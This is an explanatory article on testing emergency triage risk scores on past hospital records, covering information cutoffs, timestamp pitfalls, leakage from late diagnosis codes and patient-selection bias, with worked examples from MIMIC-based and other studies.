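# Testing clinical risk scores on past records using only what was known at triage

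## How a risk score is tested on old records, and why timing matters

A clinical risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to have a serious condition or to get much worse soon. Some scores are simple sums, such as NEWS2, a score widely used in hospitals that gives points for vital signs (such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate) outside fixed limits. Others come from machine learning models that developers fit to large numbers of past visits. Emergency department staff use both kinds to identify the few patients who cannot wait.

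Developers mostly test these tools by retrospective validation, which means running the tool on the records of patients whose care is over and comparing its scores with what happened. Old records are plentiful and already contain the outcomes, and testing a bad model on them harms no patients. Miles, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Using machine-learning risk prediction models to triage the acuity of undifferentiated patients*, counted 92 models in 25 studies, and 84 of them used only retrospective data.

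A finished record also contains what staff learned after triage. If nurses are to use a score ten minutes after a patient arrives, a fair test gives the model only what the record held at that point. Testers have to reconstruct that earlier version of the record, which is easy to get wrong.

### What staff know at the end of triage

Triage is the first short assessment on arrival, which decides how urgently a patient is seen. According to *The triage table*, a documentation page for the widely used hospital research database MIMIC, one member of staff asks the patient a series of questions and measures temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. The patient rates their pain from 0 to 10, and a free-text field holds the chief complaint, meaning the reason the patient came. A registered nurse then assigns one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index.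 A level 1 patient, such as one who is unresponsive, goes directly to a room and the triage process stops. Level 3 is for patients with stable vital signs who need two or more resources, such as blood tests or X-rays, and level 5 is for those who need none.

Staff also know the patient's age and sex, how the patient arrived, and whatever medical history the patient can give or earlier visits have left on file. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) used roughly this information from 135,470 visits. One patient in five came by ambulance. Nurses had put 1.9% of patients at level 1, 12.5% at level 2 and 48.7% at level 3. Placing nearly half of all patients in one category leaves much of the sorting undone, which is a large part of the case for risk scores.

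At triage, staff do not have most test results, the physician's note, the diagnosis codes or the patient's disposition (home, a ward or intensive care). The finished record stores these later facts together with the earlier ones. According to PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC, the emergency part of the database has a tracking table with one row for each stay. That row includes the patient's means of arrival, which the triage nurse could see, and the disposition, which nobody knew until the visit was over, but the layout does not separate the two.

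So a tester has to impose the separation, and four terms help describe how. The prediction time is when the model is supposed to give its score. The information cutoff is the rule that only data available by the prediction time may reach the model, or any person whose judgement the study compares with it. The reference standard is the method for deciding which patients had the outcome, such as checking the register for deaths, checking records for transfers to intensive care, or having a panel of physicians read charts. Leakage occurs when information from after the prediction time, or from the outcome itself, reaches the model during a test.

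### Event time and filing time

Most facts in a hospital record have two times, so applying a cutoff takes more than a simple filter on dates. Event time is when something happened to the patient, and filing time is when it became visible in the record.

Take a patient who arrives at 9:50 and whose triage ends at 10:10, which is also the prediction time. A nurse draws blood at 10:05, and the laboratory reports the result at 11:20. If the database stamps the result with the time of the blood draw, a filter that keeps everything stamped before 10:10 will let it through. In live use the model would have had no such result at 10:10, nor at 11:00. A cutoff therefore has to follow filing time, because filing time is what limits a working system. (The order for the test is a separate fact. If the nurse entered it at 10:04, the model may fairly use the information that somebody thought a blood test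 necessary.)

Databases differ in whether they record when a result became available. MIMIC's documentation for its current table of laboratory results, *labevents*, lists two times. The "charttime" column usually records when staff took the specimen, and "storetime" records when the result became available to care providers. In the older release, according to MIMIC's notes, each result has only the time the fluid was acquired, although the laboratory returns results within 4 to 12 hours. Anyone testing a triage model on that release has to assume a delay or leave the laboratory results out.

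The recorded time of a bedside observation can also be earlier than the time it was taken or entered. Paper charts divided the day into hourly blocks, and according to MIMIC's documentation, this habit carried over into electronic charting, so a measurement taken between 04:00 and 05:00 is recorded under 04:00. A pulse taken at 10:50 could therefore be recorded as 10:00 and included in a test with a 10:10 cutoff. In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a nurse who sees a patient at about 8:20 but enters the observation at 10:13 under the earlier time.

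They advise extracting both times wherever the two differ and using them for different purposes. Model inputs should be timed by when the result appeared in the system. Outcomes that researchers work out afterwards from laboratory values, such as kidney injury, should be timed by when staff took the sample, since the value describes the patient's body at that moment. In the example above, a 10:05 sample that already shows failing kidneys means the patient had the condition before the prediction time, even though nobody could know it until 11:20. The same blood test should therefore be timed at 11:20 as an input and at 10:05 when it helps to define the outcome, so a pipeline that uses one timestamp throughout will get one of the two wrong.

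Albu and colleagues also describe a check that works even if nobody spots the bad column. The researcher processes a whole admission at once, as in a retrospective study, and then processes it again in steps, adding data only up to each prediction time. The two runs should give identical inputs. If they differ, the first run has used data from after the prediction time. The check relies on the timestamps, so if the database never stored the filing time, both runs will contain the same error.

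Some databases limit how precisely a cutoff can be set. MIMIC records no times for triage observations, and its documentation suggests the arrival time as the closest approximation. The error is small for vital signs that a nurse takes within minutes of arrival, but nobody can use this database to set a cutoff at the exact minute triage ended.

Comparisons between a model and a clinician should also allow for what the clinician knows that is not in the record. A triage nurse knows the patient's pulse before typing it in, and also sees things that are never recorded, such as how the patient walked to the chair. Albu and colleagues note more generally that nurses and clinicians may know slightly more than the system holds. A study that asks a physician to judge from the filed data gives physician and model the same information, but it does not measure how well that physician would have done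 at the bedside.

### An invented cohort of 10,000 arrivals

The same example can be used to illustrate each of the later errors. Suppose 10,000 people arrive at an emergency department, and 300 of them turn out to have the outcome (sepsis, intensive care or death, depending on the tool). The model flags 1,000 patients at the end of triage, of whom 180 have the outcome.

| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
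|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 8,880 | 9,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Three measures follow from the table.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: 180 / 300 = 60%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged: 8,880 / 9,700 = 91.5%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome: 180 / 1,000 = 18%.

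The tool's usefulness depends on what staff do when it flags a patient. It misses 120 seriously ill people and raises 820 false alarms, between four and five for every true one. But a flagged patient has an 18% risk of the outcome, six times the 3% risk of an average arrival.

The four cells can also be calculated from sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients with the outcome (the prevalence). The number of true alarms is sensitivity times the number of patients with the outcome, and the number of false alarms is (1 − specificity) times the number without it. Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients had the outcome and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the same model would produce 600 true alarms and about 761 false ones, and its positive predictive value would rise from 18% to 44%.

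Suppose the 11:20 blood results leak into the test and move 30 of the 120 missed patients into the flagged group, in place of 30 flagged patients who did not have the outcome. The table then shows 210 true alarms and 790 false ones. Sensitivity rises to 70% and positive predictive value to 21%, while specificity barely moves, from 91.5% to 91.9%, because 30 patients are a tenth of those with the outcome but a tiny fraction of those without it. When the outcome is rare, a leak of this kind mainly raises measured sensitivity above what the hospital will see in practice, and a reader who checks specificity will find nothing odd.

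The choice of patients can also leak later information into the test. The invented cohort includes all 10,000 arrivals, even those who went home an hour later, because nobody could have identified them with certainty at the end of triage. Albu and colleagues give the rule that criteria for including or excluding patients should never use data from after the prediction time. One of their examples is a study of predictions during a hospital stay that leaves out the patients who died.

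### What AUROC measures

Most papers on triage models report a different number first, the AUROC (also called the AUC or C-statistic). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The invented cohort contains 300 × 9,700 such pairs, about 2.9 million, and a model with an AUROC of 0.874 would order about 2.5 million of them correctly.

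The AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models, but it describes rather poorly what a model will do on a shift. If the scores of patients with and without the outcome follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.874 and a specificity of 91.5% give a sensitivity of about 60%, as in the table. With the same AUROC and specificity, sensitivity is about 68% if the curve for patients with the outcome is 1.5 times as wide as the other, and about 50% if it is two-thirds as wide. Across these three cases, the model flags from about 150 to about 203 out of 300 ill patients.

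The AUROC does depend on how much information the model gets. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden, 2026) compared two sets of inputs on 10,000 patients from MIMIC, with death in hospital as the outcome. One set held everything from the first hour after arrival, including early laboratory results, and the other held only vital signs and simple bedside checks of consciousness and oxygen use. The same type of model reached an AUROC of 0.809 on the full set and 0.750 on the reduced one. Laboratory values accounted for less of the difference than triage observations beyond the vital signs.

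That gap is a fair measure of the value of the extra information if the information was available within the hour, which the paper leaves in some doubt. Its pipeline takes the earliest laboratory value "within one hour of arrival" without specifying which of the two timestamps defines the hour. If it is the time of the blood draw, a sample drawn at minute 50 counts, although nobody could have read the result until much later. The full set also contains a flag for readmission within 30 days. If that flag looks forward from the visit, it reveals part of the outcome, since a patient who dies in hospital cannot be readmitted. The patients were also much sicker than typical arrivals, as 12.1% died in hospital and 45.1% went to intensive care within 24 hours. The size of the gap may well be different in a more typical group of patients.

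### The state of the evidence in October 2026

Much of the published evidence reports no performance measure beyond the AUROC, as a systematic review from October 2026 shows. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) included 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Only four, all of adults in emergency departments and all published between 2018 and 2021, were similar enough to pool. Their combined AUROC for predicting critical care or deterioration was 0.874. The prediction interval, the range in which the result at a new site would be expected to fall, was 0.803 to 0.922. Within the four studies, AUROCs ranged from 0.860 to 0.894 for the models and from 0.740 to 0.797 for conventional triage.

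Those are respectable figures, and the advantage over conventional triage appears in all four. A hospital would next want the two-by-two table, but for most of the studies Ashour and colleagues could not find sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, so they pooled AUROCs instead. They did rebuild tables per 10,000 visits for the few studies that gave enough detail, assuming a prevalence where a study reported none. These tables showed 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms than with standard triage. Ashour and colleagues present these ranges as illustrations, and the ranges depend on too many assumptions to be treated as findings.

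Miles and colleagues had already found sensitivity, specificity or similar statistics for only 47 of the 92 models they examined, and only one of the 25 studies reported all four cells of the two-by-two table. Without those cells, or enough information to reconstruct them, a reader cannot work out how a leak of 30 patients would have changed the result.

Ashour and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in 6 of 14 prediction-model studies, unclear in 7 and low in 1. The weaknesses were mostly in the statistical analysis. All 14 were rated low-risk for their predictors, but this is only mildly reassuring about timing, because a reviewer working from a published paper can check that white cell count is listed as an input but usually can't check whether the count was available when the model gave its score.

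### Three kinds of hiding

An information cutoff guards against leakage by hiding later data from the model. Two people in a validation study may also need some information withheld from them, for different reasons.

Some outcomes, such as sepsis, require physicians to read the chart and decide whether they occurred. If the physicians can see that the model flagged the patient, the flag may influence their decision and make the model appear more accurate than it is. Hiding the model's output from whoever sets the reference standard prevents this problem, which is called review bias.

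In other studies, reviewers judge whether a decision was right, for instance whether a nurse should have put a patient at level 2 instead of level 3. A reviewer who knows that the patient died that night will tend to find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time. This is called hindsight bias, and hiding the outcome from the reviewer protects against it.

A study needs to redact the record differently for different people and for the model. The blood result from 11:20 must be hidden from the model, and also from anyone judging the nurse's decision at 10:10, because the nurse didn't have it. The physicians who decide whether the patient had sepsis should see the result, because they need the fullest picture they can get, but they should not see the model's score. A study can handle one of these correctly and still fail on another. Even if the model's data are cut off at exactly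 the right time, sensitivity will come out too high if the physicians saw the model's flags. Hiding information also cannot repair a record that the tool has already altered by leading staff to test flagged patients more often or treat them early enough to prevent the outcome.

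## Models that fix the cutoff at the end of triage

The moment a nurse completes an electronic triage form can serve as a natural information cutoff. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this cutoff in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*. They trained models on records from 2022 to 2025 at a large referral hospital in Luzhou, China, to predict which adults would become critically ill within three days. They were unusually careful about the timing of the data, but their choice of patients depended on something that happened after triage.

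### Three rules and one timestamp

Wu and colleagues set time zero at the moment the nurse completed the form. This was a median of 8 minutes after the patient arrived, and never more than 31 minutes.

The researchers excluded patients who had already had the outcome by the end of triage. A patient who arrives on a ventilator, for example, needs no prediction, and including such patients would add easy true positives and raise the model's measured sensitivity. This rule removed 17 visits, all by patients who had died by that point.

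They also limited the model to what staff had recorded by time zero: age, sex, arrival by ambulance, type of complaint, triage level, mental state, five vital signs, pain score and four chronic conditions. They left out laboratory results, scans, treatments and disposition, although some of these would probably have improved the predictions.

Outcomes counted if they occurred after time zero and within 72 hours of it. The qualifying events were admission to intensive care, a breathing tube or invasive ventilation, cardiopulmonary resuscitation, death in hospital, and escalation, defined as staff starting an emergency treatment such as a massive transfusion. A request for an intensive care bed or a higher triage level did not count. Two emergency physicians checked each event and its time without seeing the model's predictions or inputs, and a third settled disagreements.

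Staff may already expect the outcome in a patient who passes all these rules. Only physical arrival in intensive care counted as admission, so a patient whose doctor asked for a bed at minute 5 still counted as free of the outcome at minute 8. Of the 214 patients who later had the outcome, nurses had already put 54 at level 1, where a flag from a model changes little. They had put another 81 at level 3 or a less urgent level. A hospital would want the tool mainly for patients like these 81, but it cannot work out from a single sensitivity figure for all levels how many of them the model caught.

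Triage level is a fair input, since the nurse has assigned it by time zero. It is also a human judgement that can influence the outcome by affecting the care a patient then gets. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) evaluates a model's dependence on such judgements separately from leakage. Wu and colleagues tested for this dependence by refitting their model without the triage level, which lowered the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.817. When they also dropped escalation from the outcome, the AUROC was 0.801. The model's performance therefore did not come only from the nurse's judgement, although intensive care admission also depends on staff decisions and free beds.

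### A hold-out set that had already been examined

The final cohort had 1,842 patients, of whom 214 (11.6%) had the outcome. Wu and colleagues divided it at random into 1,289 patients for developing the models and a hold-out set of 553 for testing them. The 0.828 comes from the hold-out set and belongs to XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. With the alarm set at a predicted risk of 10.6%, the model produced this table:

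| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 105 | 147 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 384 | 406 |
| Total | 64 | 489 | 553 |

The model's sensitivity was 65.6%, its specificity 78.5% and its positive predictive value 28.6%. With only 64 outcomes, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 53% to 76%. On the same patients, NEWS2 reached an AUROC of 0.776 and an ordinary regression on triage level and vital signs reached 0.805, so most of the model's predictive information was already in a few numbers on the triage form.

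Wu and colleagues label all the hold-out results exploratory because they had already looked at this set during their original analysis. A hold-out set gives an unbiased estimate only if nobody has used its results to make choices about the model. Researchers who have seen the results can choose the model, threshold or outcome definition that happened to do well on those 553 patients, and the figures then partly reflect luck, even if every input was in the record by time zero. The original analysis had ranked models by AUROC and, where the difference was small, by sensitivity, but nobody had written that rule down beforehand. Wu and colleagues therefore stopped treating it as a planned rule and did not claim that XGBoost was the best model.

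The main estimate now comes from repeated nested cross-validation, which uses only the development patients. The procedure divides them into five groups, builds a model on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. A further four-way split within the four training groups is used to choose the model's settings, so the test patients don't affect that choice. Over ten repetitions, the mean AUROC was 0.831 for XGBoost, 0.833 for LightGBM (a similar tree method) and 0.821 for plain logistic regression. XGBoost came first in 42% of the rounds, LightGBM in 48% and logistic regression in 10%.

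The two AUROC estimates, 0.831 and 0.828, are close, so there is no sign that looking at the hold-out set inflated the AUROC. Sensitivity and specificity can't be checked this way because they were estimated only on the hold-out set that had been examined. Even a fresh random sample from the same four years would not have tested whether the model works at another hospital or in a later year.

### Choosing patients by what happened later

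Over the four years, 61,384 adult visits went through electronic triage. Wu and colleagues kept only the 2,518 (4.1%) in which the patient then entered an observation or hospital care pathway. They identified these visits from the disposition and later location in the record, so nobody could have picked them out when the nurse completed the form. They acknowledge that the results should not be generalised to everyone who comes to the department.

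Triage information does not stand in well for that later decision. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, which covers 620,729 emergency visits at three sites, found that 60.5% of the patients who stayed for admission or observation had been triaged at level 3. The two groups did differ on average, in the direction one would expect. Patients who stayed had a median age of 66, against 51 for those who went home; 30.2% against 11.0% came by ambulance, and 36.7% against 12.2% were at level 1 or 2. (Almost a third of all visits there ended in admission or observation, so the Luzhou pathway seems to be much narrower than hospital admission in general.)

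Patients who go home tend to look well at triage, so a model usually leaves them unflagged, which is correct. Excluding them from a test removes thousands of easy correct predictions and leaves the harder cases. For example, suppose the hospital keeps 2,500 of the 10,000 arrivals in the invented cohort for observation or admission, including all 300 who have the outcome. Of the 820 false alarms, 500 are patients whom staff also thought ill enough to keep, and the other 320 go home.

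| Patients in the test | False alarms | Correctly unflagged | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 arrivals | 820 | 8,880 | 91.5% | 18% |
| Only the 2,500 who stayed | 500 | 1,700 | 77.3% | 26% |
| Everyone except the 2,200 who stayed without having the outcome | 320 | 7,180 | 95.7% | 36% |

Every row uses the same model, inputs and threshold, and has a sensitivity of 60%. The last row shows the result of comparing patients who became critically ill with patients who went home, leaving out the uncertain group in between. Overall specificity is the average of the specificity among patients who stayed and among those who went home, weighted by the number of patients without the outcome in each group. Selecting patients by a later event can therefore raise or lower specificity.

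Luzhou resembles the middle row, so its 78.5% probably understates the specificity a hospital would see across all arrivals. Its published positive predictive value of 28.6% overstates the value across all arrivals, and by a much larger margin. If 11.6% of the 2,518 had the outcome and nobody outside the pathway did, there were about 290 outcomes among 61,384 visits, or one in 210. With a specificity of 78.5% for everybody, about 1.4% of flagged patients would have the outcome. With a specificity of 95% among those outside the pathway, about 5% would. A hospital that planned its staffing around 28.6% would badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

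The assumption that nobody outside the pathway had the outcome is doubtful. Some patients go home and collapse the next day, and they are the ones who most need a second opinion at triage. If 20 of the 300 ill patients in the invented cohort had gone home, and the model had flagged only 4 of them, a test on those who stayed would give a sensitivity of 176 / 280, or 63%, instead of 180 / 300, or 60%.

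Later events also removed patients at other points in the Luzhou count. Wu and colleagues could not link 271 visits to the hospital's later records. They also excluded 74 patients whom the hospital transferred elsewhere before the outcome was clear, and 92 whose 72-hour outcome they could not verify. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, a guide to studies of treatments, describes a similar problem in a comparison of knee operations that included only patients who supplied follow-up data a year after surgery. Patients lost in this way may have been more or less ill than the rest. In Luzhou, the transferred patients are the main concern, since a hospital may transfer patients because they are getting worse.

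Albu and colleagues offer two remedies for a cohort that depends on later information. Researchers can define the group by facts available at the first prediction, such as the reason for arrival or diagnoses from earlier stays, or they can delay the first prediction until the defining event has happened. For Luzhou, the first remedy would mean testing the model on all 61,384 triaged visits. The second would move time zero to the decision to keep the patient. Some blood results might be back by then, and the model would no longer be a triage tool.

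### Patients with missing vital signs

Wu and colleagues excluded another 126 patients, 5.9% of those remaining, because at least one input was missing. No single input was missing in more than 3.3% of patients. Even a small number of exclusions can affect the results if missing inputs are linked to how ill the patients were.

Delord (2026), in *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models*, gives the example of a kidney failure score that needs a urine albumin test. Doctors order the test more often when a patient's kidney function is falling or when they suspect a high risk. A study limited to patients with a recorded test therefore selects sicker patients. When kidney function and suspicion both influence who gets tested, limiting the study this way can also distort how the score's other inputs relate to the outcome.

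At triage, sicker patients can have fewer recorded measurements, because staff may skip them for a level 1 patient who needs a room at once. In the Boston emergency records, according to MIMIC, 23,415 of 425,087 stays have no triage temperature, and the removal of identifying text accounts for only 680 of those gaps. If 30 of the 300 ill patients in the invented cohort lacked a complete set of vital signs, they would get no score and no flag. Dropping them from the analysis would raise sensitivity from 60% (180 / 300) to 67% (180 / 270), even though the tool would have missed all 30 in live use.

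### What a one-hour window lets in

Some researchers instead set the cutoff at a fixed time after arrival. In a February 2026 benchmark using MIMIC-IV-ED, the public emergency records from Boston, Solaiman and colleagues allowed data from the first hour. When they limited the inputs to vital signs and bedside checks, AUROC fell from 0.809 to 0.750 for XGBoost and from 0.771 to 0.755 for random forest, another tree method, but rose from 0.668 to 0.704 for logistic regression.

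Average precision is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all possible thresholds. Random guessing would score about the same as the outcome rate, which was 0.121 for death in hospital. XGBoost scored 0.382 with the fuller inputs and 0.296 with the smaller set. For transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, random guessing would score about 0.45, and XGBoost scored 0.815 with the fuller inputs and 0.719 with the smaller set.

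If triage took as long as it typically did for the Luzhou nurses, a one-hour window would stay open for 52 minutes after triage ended. In that time staff can repeat the vital signs, start oxygen, get a result from a fast blood analyser or move the patient to intensive care. The benchmark uses the first *complete* set of vital signs, which may come from after triage if the triage nurse missed a measurement. A cutoff at the end of triage would exclude all of these later measurements and events.

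The outcome can also occur inside the window. In Luzhou, 31 of the 214 outcomes came within an hour of the end of triage, the earliest after 16 minutes. The benchmark counts intensive care transfers from the moment of arrival, so its input and outcome periods overlap. Suppose 45 of the 300 outcomes in the invented cohort fall within that hour, and the model flags 27 of them from triage data alone. If it flags the other 18 because of traces of the event itself, such as a newly fitted oxygen device, overall sensitivity rises from 60% to 66% with no benefit to patients.

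Even the smaller set of inputs may contain such traces. Solaiman and colleagues took their consciousness and oxygen-device readings from a table that, according to MIMIC's *The chartevents table*, comes from the intensive care charting system. A patient would normally have an entry there in the first hour only if intensive care staff were already charting. Patients without a consciousness reading go into an "unknown" category, so the model could use the presence of a reading as a sign of where the patient was.

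Another of the benchmark's results supports the same conclusion. When Solaiman and colleagues removed any one of the five vital signs, XGBoost's AUROC for death fell from 0.750 to between 0.586 and 0.599, which is lower than the 0.602 it reached on breathing rate alone. Vital signs carry much of the same information, so removing one should lower the AUROC much less than that. A likely explanation is that the reduced sets also lacked the consciousness and oxygen inputs. If so, those inputs account for much of the 0.750, and the benchmark is weaker evidence about ordinary vital signs at triage than it appears to be.

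### Recording the rating before the measurements

A hospital can also enforce a cutoff through the order in which staff collect information. *Combining a Modified Emergency Severity Index Score with Chief Complaints* (Schunk, Balandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this at two university hospitals in Kiel and Lübeck, Germany. Nurses first looked at the patient, noted the chief complaint and recorded an urgency rating from 1 to 5. They then measured vital signs during a second, standard triage that served as a safety net. The analysis used only the first rating. Because nurses recorded it before measuring vital signs, the measurements could not influence it, and the researchers did not need to reconstruct the order of events from timestamps.

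In a simulation on 2024 records, a rule assigned walk-in patients to either the emergency department or an outpatient clinic next door. It sent patients rated 1 or 2 to the emergency department. It sent the rest to the clinic if at least 74% of earlier patients with the same complaint and rating had gone home without admission. The rule was built on 26,845 visits and tested on 11,512.

In the test set, the rule had a sensitivity of 69.5% (the share of patients needing admission whom it assigned to the emergency department) and a specificity of 62.5% (the share of the other patients whom it assigned to the clinic). In the building set, assigning patients rated 1 to 3 to the department and the rest to the clinic had given a sensitivity of 54.5% and a specificity of 63.1%. Of the 6,241 test patients whom the rule assigned to the clinic, 909 had needed admission, 20 had gone directly to intensive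 care, intermediate care or a stroke unit, and 8 had died.

These figures cannot be ranked against those from Luzhou, because hospital admission is a much more common and less severe outcome. The choice of patients is easier to compare. Schunk and colleagues studied walk-in patients, whom staff can identify on arrival, and so avoided Luzhou's main weakness. They excluded 314 patients who left before seeing a physician, which staff could not have known on arrival, but these were under 1% of the total.

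Schunk and colleagues also kept their test set separate when they changed the rule. Of 96 patients in the building set who needed one of the high-care units but whom an early version had wrongly sent to the clinic, 30 had come with headache and 29 with dizziness. The researchers added an override that sends patients with either complaint to the emergency department, then checked the revised rule on the other 11,512 visits.

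This way of enforcing a cutoff requires the hospital to change its routine before collecting data, so it does not work for existing records. It hides only the measurements, so a nurse can still see that a patient is pale or short of breath. This is fair because a nurse using the rule on a real shift would see the same.

### A procedure for building a triage cutoff

The steps below apply to a score that a tool calculates once, at the end of triage. A score recalculated during a patient's stay needs a separate cutoff for each calculation.

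1. Choose the event that triggers the score, such as the nurse completing the form, and name the database field that records it. If no such field exists, as in the Boston records, use only the contents of the triage form and facts known on arrival. A one-hour window is not a substitute.

2. List every patient who reached that event. Remove only those whom staff could have ruled out at the time, for instance by age or means of arrival, and those who already had the outcome. Do not select on disposition, length of stay or later tests. If the tool is meant only for admitted patients, move the prediction time to the admission decision. Publish the number of patients left after each step.

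3. Admit an input only if its filing time (for a Boston blood test, MIMIC's "storetime") is no later than the prediction time. Leave out diagnosis codes from the current visit, which staff usually assign after it ends. Check which unit of the hospital produced each table, since a reading from an intensive care chart also reveals where the patient was.

4. Recover the version of each entry that existed at the prediction time. Albu and colleagues warn that an extracted timestamp may give the last modification instead of the original entry. If a nurse enters a pulse at 10:05 and corrects it at 11:30, a model running at 10:10 would have had the uncorrected value. Use the audit log if there is one. Otherwise, run the test with and without the doubtful fields and report both results.

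5. Treat an entry that somebody back-dated as new information at the time of typing. Look for wrong dates as well. PhysioNet removed observations more than a year outside the emergency stay, most of them typing errors, but a slip of an hour or a day would survive that filter. Correct values only with automatic rules that the live system can also run, such as converting a temperature that was plainly entered in Celsius. If researchers repair the test data by hand, the model gets cleaner inputs than it will have on a shift.

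6. Start counting outcomes immediately after the prediction time, and fix the length of the window in advance. Date each outcome by when it happened to the patient. Follow the people who went home as well, through death registers and return visits, and report how many could not be traced.

7. Keep patients with missing inputs in the test, and fill the gaps with a rule learned from the development patients alone. If the tool would give no score, count the patient as unflagged. Report how many of these patients had the outcome.

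8. Fix the model, the threshold and the rules above before anyone sees results from the test set, preferably one from a later year. Publish all four cells of the two-by-two table. If the results then lead to a change in the model, test the new version on patients whose results nobody has seen.

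## Diagnosis codes and other data that arrive later than they seem to

The cutoff procedure excludes diagnosis codes from the current visit, but many published studies use them anyway. A diagnosis code is a short label from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list that hospitals use largely for billing. Codes are convenient inputs because nearly every admission has some and they identify the patient's illness in a form a computer can read.

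### How a late code comes to look early

In the MIMIC database, trained staff choose diagnosis codes by reading signed clinical notes, and the hospital bills for them at discharge, according to the documentation page for the table of codes, *diagnoses_icd*. The codes can therefore describe anything that happened during the stay. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is diagnosed with appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and several days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. Staff could have coded only the abdominal pain on arrival, but the finished record also has codes for the appendicitis, the shock and the cardiac arrest.

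The MIMIC diagnosis table lists each code with a patient number and an admission number, but no time. When a researcher joins it to the admissions table, the arrival time and a code such as "cardiac arrest" appear in the same row, as if staff had known both on arrival. A timestamp filter can't remove the code because the code has no timestamp.

Albu and colleagues suggest dating such codes to the end of the admission, which keeps them out of every earlier prediction. *TWICE* (2026), a model that forecasts the course of intensive care patients, uses this approach. reprodicu's *WIP OMOP CDM v5 4 FORMAT*, the working notes of a project that converts intensive care databases to a common layout, instead describes assigning the codes to the end of each intensive care stay, although staff assign them at the end of the whole hospital stay. Suppose a patient leaves intensive care on day 3, has a cardiac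 arrest on a ward on day 6 and dies on day 9. In the converted database, the code for the arrest would appear on day 3. A tester who filtered by date could still include it in predictions made before the arrest, and would have less reason to suspect it than a code with no date.

### Predicting death from billing codes alone

Ramadan and colleagues tested how well the diagnosis codes from a hospital admission predict whether that admission ends in death. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering 180,640 patients who came to the emergency department or intensive care in Boston between 2008 and 2019. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. The researchers trained three kinds of model on the codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or medications. They tested the models on the most recent fifth of the admissions, after removing patients who also appeared in the training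 data.

Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and random forest 0.971. Ramadan and colleagues note that these scores are higher than those of published models that were given most of the rest of the record.

This is because of the codes the models used. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. Bleeding around the brain with deep coma had the largest odds ratio, 390, although its 95% interval ran from 29 to more than 5,000. The random forest relied most on the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. These codes record that the patient was dying or that staff had stopped trying to prevent the death, so a model that uses them gives no useful warning.

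Deleting the obvious codes would not solve the problem. A researcher looking for suspicious inputs would probably have kept the 17th most important code for XGBoost, a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians take the trouble to document such minor conditions when a patient is fairly stable, which would make the code a sign of survival.

If a test on the invented cohort of 10,000 arrivals included late codes, the model might flag 90 of the 120 ill patients it otherwise misses. If those 90 replaced 90 false alarms, sensitivity would rise from 60% to 90% and positive predictive value from 18% to 27%, but specificity would rise only from 91.5% to 92.5%.

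To see how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for prediction studies that used MIMIC. They ranked the results by citations per year and screened them until they had 100 studies. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs. The documentation for both versions of the database states that the codes are produced after discharge.

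The review does not give the size of the error in those 37 studies. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the models without the codes, and a study that used codes only to note diabetes would lose much less performance than one that included codes for cardiac arrest. They also did not compare their own models with versions limited to information from early in the stay. The AUROC of 0.976 shows how much information about the outcome the codes contain. The share of published papers with the problem may also differ outside MIMIC. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that it is at least as high in private hospital data, which outsiders are less able to check, but they could not test this.

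### Codes a model may use

A triage model may use codes from earlier visits if they were final before the prediction time. For example, it may use a code for diabetes or heart failure from a patient's last admission, because that code is on file when the patient arrives. But a hospital may not yet have coded a visit that ended a few days ago, and Ramadan and colleagues warn that disputes with insurers can lead to later edits.

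An error in linking visits can also include the current admission in a patient's history, so that diagnosis codes assigned after triage look like past diagnoses. Albu and colleagues suggest training a trial model and checking which inputs matter most. If a history of bloodstream infection is the best predictor of a bloodstream infection in the current stay, the researcher should check whether that history includes the current stay.

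American hospitals also mark whether each condition was present on admission. Coders add this flag after they assign the diagnosis code, so neither is available at triage. The flag may correctly show that a patient arrived with sepsis, even if nobody knew it for two days. The problem list, which clinicians update during care, is a better source if the database stores the time of each entry, but MIMIC does not include a problem list.

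Ramadan and colleagues recommend that papers state where each type of input came from and when it became available, which would let reviewers check the timing.

### Items that reveal how long a patient stayed

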